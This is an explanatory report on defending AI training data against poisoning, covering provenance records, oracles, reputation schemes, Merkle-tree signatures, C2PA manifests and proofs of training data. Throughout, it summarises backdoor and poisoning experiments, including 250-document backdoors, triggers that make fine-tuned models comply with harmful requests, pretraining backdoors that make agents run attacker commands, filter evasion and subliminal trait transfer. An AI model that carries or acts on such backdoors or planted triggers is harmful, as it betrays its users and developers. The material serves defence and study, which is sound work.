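# Trusted inputs for AI: provenance records, oracles and data-provider reputation as defences against poisoned data

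## Data supply, poisoning and the three safeguards

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from data, and developers rarely produce all of that data themselves. They copy it from the web, buy it, pay people to write or label it, or accept it from users. Anyone who can add to this data has some influence over the resulting model. Researchers have studied abuse of that influence since at least 2006, when one group attacked software that learned to recognise computer worms.

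Three kinds of safeguard offer some assurance about the data that goes into an AI system. Provenance records document where data came from and what happened to it. Oracles, systems that fetch outside data for a program, give assurance about which source supplied it. Reputation and payment schemes reward suppliers whose data proves reliable. All three certify something about the supplier or the route the data took, but developers mostly want to know whether the data is true. It is an open question how far a certified origin supports the conclusion that it is.

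*Props for Machine-Learning Security* (Juels and Koushanfar, 2024) illustrates most of the problem with an example. A company called MediModels is training a model to diagnose illness, and a patient, Alice, wants to contribute her health record from her provider, BigHospital. She can log in to the hospital's website, download the record as a PDF and send it to MediModels. But MediModels cannot tell whether the file is the hospital's record, an edited copy or something Alice made up. The secure connection between her browser and the website does not help, because it does not attach a signature to the data that a third party could check later. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that retells the example, adds that on today's web MediModels could be sure only if it got the record directly from the hospital or the hospital signed its files.

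Juels and Koushanfar warn that forged records could corrupt the model beyond repair, but they don't measure this. Experiments would be needed to find out how many forgeries it would take.

### How data reaches a model

Developers usually train large language models in stages, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a huge quantity of mostly raw internet text. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts it with a much smaller, higher-quality dataset, such as example answers written by people and people's judgements of which answer is better. Retrieval at run time does not change the model's parameters. When a user asks a question, the system looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. A bad document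 in a retrieval store can therefore affect an answer only if the system fetches it, and removing it prevents further harm. Deleting a bad document from the pretraining set after training does not remove its effect on the parameters.

Developers scrape the web for pretraining data because no other source is large enough. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would ideally be trained on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any team could read. Publishers of scraped datasets may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself. What a developer downloads then depends on who controls those addresses that day, and an attacker can buy some of them.

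When developers buy or license data, they deal with a named seller under a contract instead of many unknown authors. This gives them someone to hold responsible, although the seller may itself have scraped the data or bought it from somebody else. Juels and Koushanfar describe negotiations over private data as legally complex and laborious. Developers can also start from another company's pretrained model or hire an outside firm to do the training, but then tampering can happen where they can't see it.

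Paid labelling matters most in fine-tuning, where developers may collect example answers and preference judgements from many people. Any of these people could introduce poisoned data, and so could any user who contributes data, whether deliberately, as Alice does, or just by using a product. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn language from the people who talked to it, and it learned offensive statements. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) counts this case among the signs that poisoning already happens in practice.

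In federated learning, the developer sends the model to the participants, each participant trains it on its own data, which it does not share, and a server combines the changes they send back. Predictive text on mobile phones uses this method, and a group of hospitals could use it to train a shared diagnostic model without pooling patients' records. But the developer cannot inspect the data. Allen and colleagues note that federated learning does not guarantee the integrity of participants' data or that they ran the training honestly, and a malicious participant can skip the data and send a doctored change to the model.

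### Poisoning: aims and points of entry

Data poisoning means deliberately placing or altering data so that a model trained on it, or reading it, behaves as the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues limit the term to attacks during training, and classify planted text that a model reads at run time as "indirect prompt injection". The wider definition is more useful for judging safeguards, because a developer could require the same certificate for a training record as for a retrieved page.

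Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning by aim. Indiscriminate poisoning tries to make the model worse at everything. An early attack on spam filters added spam padded with long runs of words from ordinary mail to the training data, which made the filter block legitimate messages. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen cases and leaves the rest alone; with MediModels, that might mean missing one disease in one group of patients. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that introduced the idea, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. For a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase.

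Poisoning can also threaten privacy. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, cite results in which poisoned data made it easier to work out whose records a model had trained on, which would be serious for patients.

Of these aims, indiscriminate poisoning is the easiest for a developer to notice, because it lowers ordinary accuracy scores. Targeted poisoning and backdoors can leave those scores almost unchanged, and Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". According to Allen and colleagues, nobody has a generally effective way to find backdoors, even with access to the model's parameters. Researchers have also found backdoors in pretrained models that survived both fine-tuning and further safety training. These difficulties are a large part of the case for checking data before training.

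Data can be corrupted at its source, in transit or in storage. At the source, the attacker does not need to break in. Extremists once uploaded pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to poison Google's image search. In transit, someone can alter data that started out sound, as Alice would by editing her PDF. Allen and colleagues give a subtler example, a bank statement with hidden text that a loan officer cannot see but that leads the lender's model to read inflated balances. Once the data is stored, anyone with write access to the dataset can change it. The stored memory of AI agents can be changed in the same way. In tests on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency, small changes to that memory could lead agents to make unauthorised transactions.

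### Where the safeguards came from

A provenance record documents where data came from, who handled it and how they changed it. Such records grew out of database research and scientific computing, where people wanted to trace a wrong figure back to its source table or repeat an analysis years later. A plain log is enough among colleagues with no reason to cheat, but a record that has to withstand an attacker needs cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes, and a digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular piece of data. In photography, for example, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard under which a camera or editing program attaches a signed account of an image's origin and later edits.

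Oracles were developed for blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep in agreement. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can read only what is already on the ledger, so a contract that pays out when a flight is late needs something to bring in the flight data. Because the payment is automatic, people have a motive to supply false data, and developers built oracles to make that harder. An oracle is a system that fetches outside data and gives assurance about its source, though it is not infallible. A privacy-preserving oracle also proves a fact about a user's private web data without revealing the rest, for example that Alice's credit score at a named bank is above 700. Vendors often sell these as zkTLS. Some rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that can attest which program it is running. An attestation is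 a signed statement, by hardware or an organisation, about what ran or which data went in. Others use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else about the data behind it. Juels and Koushanfar propose using these tools for AI in what they call protected pipelines, or "props". Alice would fetch her record through an app that proves it came from BigHospital's website, and the hospital would not have to change its servers or even know that the app exists.

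Reputation systems developed in online marketplaces and file-sharing networks, where strangers had to decide whether to deal with one another. A reputation score summarises a supplier's past conduct as a number, which a developer can use to decide how far to trust the next contribution. One way to produce the score is to judge contributions against a trusted reference set, a small body of independently verified data. For cases where nobody can check the true answer, economists have proposed peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's. Another method, taken from blockchains, is to require a stake, money that a supplier deposits and loses if found to have cheated. All of these methods are vulnerable to the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent participants and so can vouch for itself or escape a bad reputation by starting again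 under a new identity.

### Four claims about a piece of data

Someone who calls data "verified" may mean any of four things. Integrity means the data has not changed since a stated moment. Origin authenticity means it came from the named source. Source honesty means the source reports what it believes or observed, without intent to deceive. Data accuracy means the data is true, whoever supplied it.

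Alice's record can fail on each of these separately. If she downloads it and alters a test result, it loses its integrity. If she writes a new document on the hospital's letterhead, its origin is false, even if the medical history in it is correct. If the hospital exaggerates diagnoses to bill more, the source is dishonest, although its signature on the file is still valid. If a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, an honest hospital supplies an authentic, unaltered record that is wrong.

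These are easy to confuse because the literature uses "integrity" for several of them. Juels and Koushanfar use it for proof that data comes from trustworthy sources, which covers both the data's origin and a judgement about the source. Allen and colleagues use "data integrity" to mean that a program correctly fetched data from the web. For Vassilev and colleagues, an AI system suffers an "integrity violation" when an attacker makes it perform against its purpose.

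| Safeguard | Integrity | Origin authenticity | Source honesty | Data accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance record with hashes and signatures | Yes, from the moment of hashing or signing | Yes, if the key really belongs to the named source and nobody has stolen it | No | No |
| Oracle | Yes, between the source's server and the recipient | Yes, for the website named | No | No |
| Reputation and payment | No | No | Gives a reason to be honest, without proof | Only as far as somebody can check reports against a reference set or other reports |

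The argument for relying on origin anyway is that a good source is a good proxy for accurate data. Allen and colleagues give the example of a weather site. An oracle can show that a report of rain came from the site but not that it is raining, though the site's general reliability is often strong evidence that it is. The argument has some force for banks, because a borrower who must submit statements through an oracle can no longer doctor the file, and any deception has to work within what the bank's own systems allow.

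How much protection this gives depends on who can write to the source. A social media platform can pass the same oracle check as a bank, yet according to the same survey, an untrusted user can plant malicious text in a post. Hospitals fall between the two, because clinicians write the records but base much of them on what patients say. Suppose Alice invents a symptom during a consultation. The doctor notes it in good faith, and the hospital stores it unaltered. Alice has to attend an appointment to introduce false data this way, but the oracle then certifies it as BigHospital's record.

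C2PA has a similar gap. If someone displays an AI-generated picture on a good screen and photographs it with a compliant camera, the new file will carry valid credentials identifying it as an authentic photograph.

Accurate data can still be poisoned. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. For example, an attacker might submit files to a malware database and let antivirus software label them, perhaps correctly. Individually accurate records can also mislead as a set if a supplier sends only those that support one conclusion.

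### What the evidence can show

Formal proof works best on the cryptographic parts. A proof can establish how hard it is to forge a signature, given assumptions about keys and about what an attacker can compute. It does not cover anything that happened before the signing, and few such proofs exist for the models themselves. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the learning algorithms in common use have no information-theoretic security proofs, so developers adopt many defences because they appear to work. Economic theory can show when honesty is a supplier's best strategy, if suppliers behave as the theory assumes.

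Researchers can establish cause by training models with and without the poison, or with and without the defence, and comparing them. But the results cover only the attacks they tried. Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 published defences against a related threat, inputs manipulated at run time, by tailoring an attack to each. There is even less evidence about data from certified sources. Allen and colleagues expect that accepting only authenticated data would limit a poisoner, but they call this an intuition that still needs substantiating, and they list even the choice of a security metric as an open question.

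Field observation covers practice outside the laboratory, including how often real records are incomplete and how deployed oracles fail. It is biased towards visible failures, such as Tay. A backdoor can go unnoticed until someone uses its trigger, so a shortage of reported cases is only weak evidence of safety. The industry survey that Cinà and colleagues cite, in which poisoning ranked as the largest concern, measures how worried respondents were, not how often poisoning occurs.

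Official documents show what a government recommends or requires, and from when. NIST's taxonomy, for instance, is based on a literature review and conversations with experts, and its guidance is voluntary. Audits and experiments are needed to show whether companies follow such guidance and whether doing so makes their models harder to poison.

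## Experiments on how little poisoned data is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in a language model, whether it trained on 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, reports what were then the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning. The group came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

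Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more data, so this would make large models the hardest to poison. If an attacker instead needs the same number of poisoned documents for a model of any size, large models are no safer than small ones, and their bigger datasets give the attacker more places to put those documents.

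### Pretraining runs

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to vary the quantity of clean data without changing the model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

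The simple backdoor was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. By the end of training, the rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

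The table compares the 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, with the old assumption. The middle two shares and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents of the same length needed to make up 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
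| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training from a saved copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update. The researchers suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, but they did not test this directly.

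A poisoned Pythia model scored within about one percentage point of the clean one on seven standard benchmarks.

### Fine-tuning runs

A company like MediModels might well fine-tune an existing model, and attacks on fine-tuning needed even fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, GPT-3.5-turbo. The backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger and refuse the rest. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the fine-tuning data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

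In one Llama run with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without the trigger, and 93% of those with a similar but wrong phrase. When the researchers repeated the language-switching test on GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time at all three dataset sizes.

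Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results. With n examples, b of them poisoned, the success rate is roughly (2/n) raised to the power 0.9^b. The number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate therefore grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to the number needed. They caution that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so the exact figure means little.

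The developer's training settings mattered more than the size of the dataset. On a set of 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour under one training recipe, and developers should not assume that a smaller number is safe.

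### Counts, shares and screening errors

If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the corpus grows, a safeguard has to limit their number rather than their proportion. Suppose a developer screens a billion documents and lets in one bad document per million. The corpus would then contain 1,000 bad documents, four times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. If an attack instead required 0.1% of the corpus, the attacker would need a million documents, and the 1,000 that passed screening would be far too few.

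The 1,000 documents are dangerous only if they are designed to create the same backdoor. Unrelated errors from a thousand sources would not add up to one, so the worry is an attacker who keeps submitting poisoned documents until enough get through. Whatever the size of the corpus, getting 250 of them past a filter that misses 1% takes 25,000 attempts, or 250,000 if the filter misses only 0.1%.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated a comparable rate for text that strangers post in comment sections. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them on live sites. About 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had comments, 72% of the injected comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of an open training dataset. Multiplied together, these rates give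 a chance of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do that with automated commenting.

The same reasoning applies to limits on suppliers. A rule that no supplier may provide more than 0.01% of a billion-document corpus still allows each one 100,000 documents, and this allowance grows with the corpus while the number an attacker needs stays about the same. A limit of 100 documents per supplier would match the number that failed in the pretraining runs, but it would have been too high for the fine-tuning runs. A Sybil attacker with three accounts could also send 300 documents, a weakness of any defence that relies on contributor identity.

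Such a limit also makes little sense for a hospital with a million records. The developer has to rely on large suppliers to be honest and to control who writes their records.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues measured their pretraining backdoors before post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a product, and they say explicitly that they did not demonstrate an attack that lasts through realistic post-training. Their results give some reason to think it might not. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. They then simulated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia a similar exercise cut it almost to zero.

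Two results from 2026 also favour the defender, because later clean training weakened or removed the effect of the poison. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a backdoor worked more than 90% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. It stopped working after clean preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on training data in which 0.1% was comments favouring one brand over a rival. The comments shifted the largest model's preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. The smallest model kept 7.4 of 18.6 points.

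Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite pattern. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned data, then turned each into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using only clean data for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%. Clean versions of the models never produced the command.

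It is unclear why larger models lost the poisoned behaviour in one study and kept it in the other. Graf and colleagues tried to shift a general preference, while Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command. Hu and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if any one of 32 tries worked. That is reasonable for an agent that will encounter the trigger many times, but it gives a higher success rate than single tries would.

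Their result also took far more poison than 250 documents. The main runs used 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single run, and a run with twenty times as much poison gave only 0.8%, so the results at these smaller amounts are mostly noise. Hu and colleagues never varied the corpus size, so they did not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for a behaviour like this.

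The experiments provide evidence that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor in a model that has only been pretrained, and that a much larger amount of poisoned data can plant a dangerous one that survives clean post-training. They have not shown that a few hundred documents are enough to plant a dangerous backdoor that survives post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly says that the 250-document result does not prove that an attacker could teach a frontier model to steal data.

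The experiments also stop well short of the largest models. The 520-billion-parameter model in the estimate that Vassilev and colleagues cite would be about 40 times larger than the biggest model tested and would train on about 40 times as much data. The poison count barely changed over a twentyfold range of clean data, so it may well hold at larger scales, but that is an extrapolation. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs but say they could not afford to check. They also point out that many developers now add a stage of high-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and that nobody knows how this stage changes the effect of the poison.

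### What filters catch

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, used an unusually indirect attack to make models learn a secret reply to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. A developer searching the data for the secret text would therefore find nothing. The purpose was to let a dataset's owner detect that someone had trained on it. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

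Yet an off-the-shelf quality classifier, which developers use to discard badly written text, marked every poisoned sample as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues had not tried to disguise the samples, which read as strings of unrelated words. They also suggest filtering by perplexity, but they give the poisoned samples' scores without clean-text scores for comparison, so it is harder to judge how well that would work.

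Filtering might well have removed the gibberish documents in the 250-document experiments too, but Souly and colleagues mixed them straight into the training data and left filtering to future work. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this on similar material and found that it removed the gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of the false claims about brands survived because they read like normal text.

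Quality filters are not designed to detect malicious text. In tests by Graf and colleagues, the filters removed about 94% of the pages with injected comments, but also about 93% of the pages with ordinary ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. Hu and colleagues found that their most effective poison was plain technical prose. They argue that a filter would have few signs by which to identify it and would need to catch nearly all of it.

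Developers cannot count on repairing the model afterwards either. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarise a multi-year backdoor research programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. They call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, and report that methods for finding statistical oddities in a model's parameters are much less effective on large models. They recommend sourcing data carefully and checking where models come from, alongside filtering and monitoring the system in use.

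This strengthens the case for provenance, but only as one layer of defence. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous comments, which would use information about who can write to a source. Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the origin of pretraining data as part of an agent's security. But because nobody can guarantee clean data, they consider it more practical to check the agent's commands before they run.

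### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

In all the attacks described so far, the poisoned text differs from clean text in some way that an inspector might notice. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is harder to defend against. A "teacher" language model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, generates data unrelated to that trait, and a "student" model acquires the trait by training on the data.

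*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, fine-tune a student model on the rest without showing it the instruction, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, for a few animals, in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

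Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on teacher and student starting from the same parameters. In a simplified version, the teacher's trait comes from a small change d to those parameters. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a matrix describing how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. Training the student to close that gap moves its parameters in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this direction and d is dᵀJᵀJd, which equals the squared length of Jd and so cannot be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, a small training step therefore either moves the student towards the teacher or has no effect in that direction. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. Consistent with this, they found no transfer between models that started from different parameters.

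Later work disputes how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. In one test, a student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same background instruction as in training, and in 13% when given none.

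Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when they trained a whole model, but theirs had only 160 million parameters, whereas Nief and colleagues mainly used models of 4 and 7 billion. They also found much weaker transfer between models that differed in starting parameters, training data, size or design. Between identical models, 97% of the students favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in the comparison group did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When both the starting parameters and the order of the training data differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when both models derive from the same model.

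These experiments mostly concern favourite animals, and they do not show that an attacker could pass on something dangerous this way at scale. They matter for provenance because no single record is false or malicious, and a list of random numbers cannot be checked for accuracy. A developer who knew that a copy of the student's own base model had produced the list would be aware of a risk that reading it would not reveal. Testing the student afterwards cannot fully replace knowing the source, because a student can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, and according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a test for the original trait alone can miss them.

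A useful record would have to contain more than the teacher's name. In the original set-up, the teacher was an ordinary model with an extra instruction, so a signed statement that the data came from Qwen2.5-7B would be true but would omit the instruction. Even a record of the teacher's measured preferences might not be enough. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer bears using synthetic documents. When they moved the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning, the teachers preferred bears about as strongly but passed on much less of the preference.

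## What hashes, signatures and proofs of training guarantee

Suppose BigHospital supplies MediModels with a million patient records. MediModels needs to know that the files it trains on are the ones the hospital sent, and an auditor may later want to check one record without receiving the other 999,999. Hashes and digital signatures make both possible, and a public log adds evidence of when the hospital signed. Newer methods check whether a developer trained its model on the data it named.

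### One signature for a whole collection

If the hospital signs each record separately, anyone handling the delivery can remove some records without invalidating the signatures on the rest. A Merkle tree avoids this by reducing the whole collection to a single hash, which the hospital signs.

If there are eight records, the hospital first hashes each one to get h1 to h8. It joins these in pairs and hashes each pair, so that h1 and h2 produce h12, h3 and h4 produce h34, and so on. It does the same with the four results to get h1234 and h5678, then hashes those two together to get the root. If someone changes record 3, then h3, h34, h1234 and the root all change, and the hospital's signature no longer matches the root.

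To check that record 3 belongs to the collection, an auditor needs the record, the signed root and three more hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. She hashes the record to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. The result should equal the root. She does not see the other seven records, but she could test a guess about record 4 by hashing it and comparing the result with h4. Adding a random value to each record before hashing prevents this.

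The auditor needs one more hash each time the collection doubles in size. She needs three for eight records, because eight is 2³, and thirty for a billion, because a billion is just under 2³⁰. With SHA-256, a common hash function with 32-byte outputs, those thirty hashes take up 960 bytes. A plain list of a billion hashes would take up 32 gigabytes.

All this assumes that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash, and that the auditor knows which key belongs to the hospital. Even then, the tree does not show that the collection is complete. A hospital that leaves out every patient who got worse can sign the root of what remains, and every membership proof will succeed.

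A signature also carries no reliable date, because the signer's computer supplies the time and the signer can set it wrongly. An append-only log helps. Its operator adds each signed root as a new entry and keeps a Merkle tree over all the entries. Anyone who has saved an earlier root of the log can ask for proof that the current tree extends the earlier one, and an operator who has deleted or changed an old entry cannot provide it. The operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so users have to compare the roots they receive.

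### Manifests for datasets and models

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, by Stokes, England and Kane, describes VAMP, a 2021 design that combines hashes, signatures and a log. They adapted it from a system for authenticating photographs, video and audio. The creator of a dataset writes a manifest, a small file that contains the dataset's identifier, location, type, copyright notice and hash. The creator signs the manifest with a key that a certificate authority has tied to their identity, and the manifest or its hash goes into the log. The log returns a receipt that lets users check the entry later without querying the log.

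Before training, the developer checks the signatures on the data and the training software, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the recorded ones. After training, the developer writes a manifest for the model, with pointers to the manifests of the datasets it was trained on. A user can follow these pointers from a fine-tuned model to its base model and from there to the original data.

Large datasets are harder to check. Models train on small batches, and VAMP can store a hash of each batch for the developer to verify during training. But developers often choose the batch size by experiment, so the dataset's creator has to compute hashes for every size a developer might try. A Merkle tree over single records would avoid this.

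C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites the VAMP paper and recommends a similar structure. Its main example is a model that marks out brain tumours. The manifest has three parts:

- **Assertions** are statements about the file. One gives the model's type and version, and another gives a web address for the file, together with a hash that ties the manifest to its contents.
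- **Ingredients** are the things that went into the model. The example lists the network's structure, its parameters and its training dataset, each with an address and a hash.
- **The signature** shows who made these statements and that nobody has changed them since.

A dataset's manifest can contain a "collection data hash", a list of files and their hashes. In C2PA's example, the list covers the training, test and evaluation portions, because an attacker could also do damage by moving data between them. Most dataset formats can't embed a manifest, so it is usually a separate file.

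The same format can describe later stages. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. The manifest for a model's output has an optional entry for the prompt, such as the instruction to love cats in the subliminal-learning experiments. But only whoever generated the data knows whether a recorded prompt is complete.

C2PA's example manifest also labels two file formats the wrong way round. According to the accompanying text, the network's structure is in an XML file and its parameters are in a binary file. The manifest gives all three ingredients the same hash, presumably as a placeholder. If someone signed this manifest, software would reject the hashes when it compared them with real files, but the signature check would not catch the swapped labels, and somebody would have to look at the files to find them.

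### False records and stolen keys

Stokes and colleagues contrast their approach with statistical poison detectors, which miss some attacks and raise false alarms. Comparing hashes is far more reliable, but it only detects changes made after the creator signed the dataset, so it would not have stopped most of the attacks in the poisoning experiments. If someone plants 250 documents on the web before a scraper collects them, the dataset's creator hashes and signs them along with everything else. Stokes and colleagues did not test their design on a poisoned dataset.

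Their main reply to doubts about the signer is that users can usually find out who it is. They argue that this is easier for machine-learning files than for photographs, because there are far fewer such files. That is plausible for a well-known dataset with one publisher, but knowing the publisher does not identify the millions of people who wrote the pages inside it. None of VAMP's main manifest fields describes how the creator collected the data.

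C2PA suggests recording more, including the tools that prepared the data, the training settings and the security of the computers. These are still claims by the signer. But signing makes it harder to deny having made a claim that turns out to be false, so a supplier with a reputation or a contract to lose takes a risk by lying.

Statistical analysis can show that the training, test and evaluation portions resemble one another. The guidance overstates its power by suggesting that it could also prove that nobody cherry-picked the portions and that they represent the real world. If BigHospital left the same kind of patient out of all three, they would still match, and only outside data about patients would reveal the gap.

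A stolen key is a harder problem, because a thief's signature looks the same as the owner's. The hospital can ask the certificate authority to revoke the certificate once it discovers the theft, but users must still decide which of its earlier signatures to trust. Stokes and colleagues point out that a log preserves the order of publication, so a thief can't sign a file today and pass it off as an entry from last year. The hospital can also watch the log for entries it did not make. However, revoking the certificate comes too late if MediModels has already trained on a forged dataset.

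### Checking the training run

A model's manifest may list a clean dataset as an ingredient even if the developer trained on something else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a "proof of training data" to address this problem. The developer gives a verifier an account of the training run. With high probability, the verifier should accept a truthful account and reject any account a cheating developer could feasibly compute that names a dataset other than the one used.

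They offer a set of tests that caught the attacks they tried. They call it an opening proposal and do not claim to have met this definition.

The developer gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and the model's parameters saved at regular checkpoints, and the verifier looks for signs that this training history is false. The verifier does not repeat the entire run, because a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

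To make a false history harder to construct, Choi and colleagues tie the run to its data from the start. The developer hashes every example, joins the hashes, adds a short random number and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), random number)

The value s determines both the model's starting parameters and the order in which it reads the data. Changing a single bit of one example changes both. No known efficient method therefore lets a developer finish training and then find innocent-looking data that would have led to the same model.

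Another test uses memorisation. The researchers compared how well the model predicted a training example with how well it predicted text it had never trained on. The model's advantage on the example peaked at the first checkpoint after it had trained on that example. A verifier can check a 1% sample of the data for this peak, which fabricated checkpoints don't show.

The same measurement puts an upper limit on how much data the developer skipped. For each example, the verifier calculates how far the advantage rose between two checkpoints, then finds the value below which 10% of unseen examples fall. Skipped examples behave like unseen ones, so 10% of them should fall below that value too. If 6% of the supposedly used examples do, the developer skipped at most 60% of them. A high limit is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the developer skipped data. To investigate,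 the verifier retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next and compares the result with the developer's.

Choi and colleagues tested these methods on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on published Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training, and retraining suspicious stretches takes more. The verifier must see the developer's confidential data, parameters and code, and needs hardware that can repeat part of the run.

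Undisclosed data is the hardest case. The memorisation test cannot find it, since the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. In the GPT-2 experiments, the researchers added either 50% more data of the same kind or 5% more of a different kind to one of 18 stretches of training. Both additions left an unusually large change in the parameters, and retraining that stretch confirmed the discrepancy.

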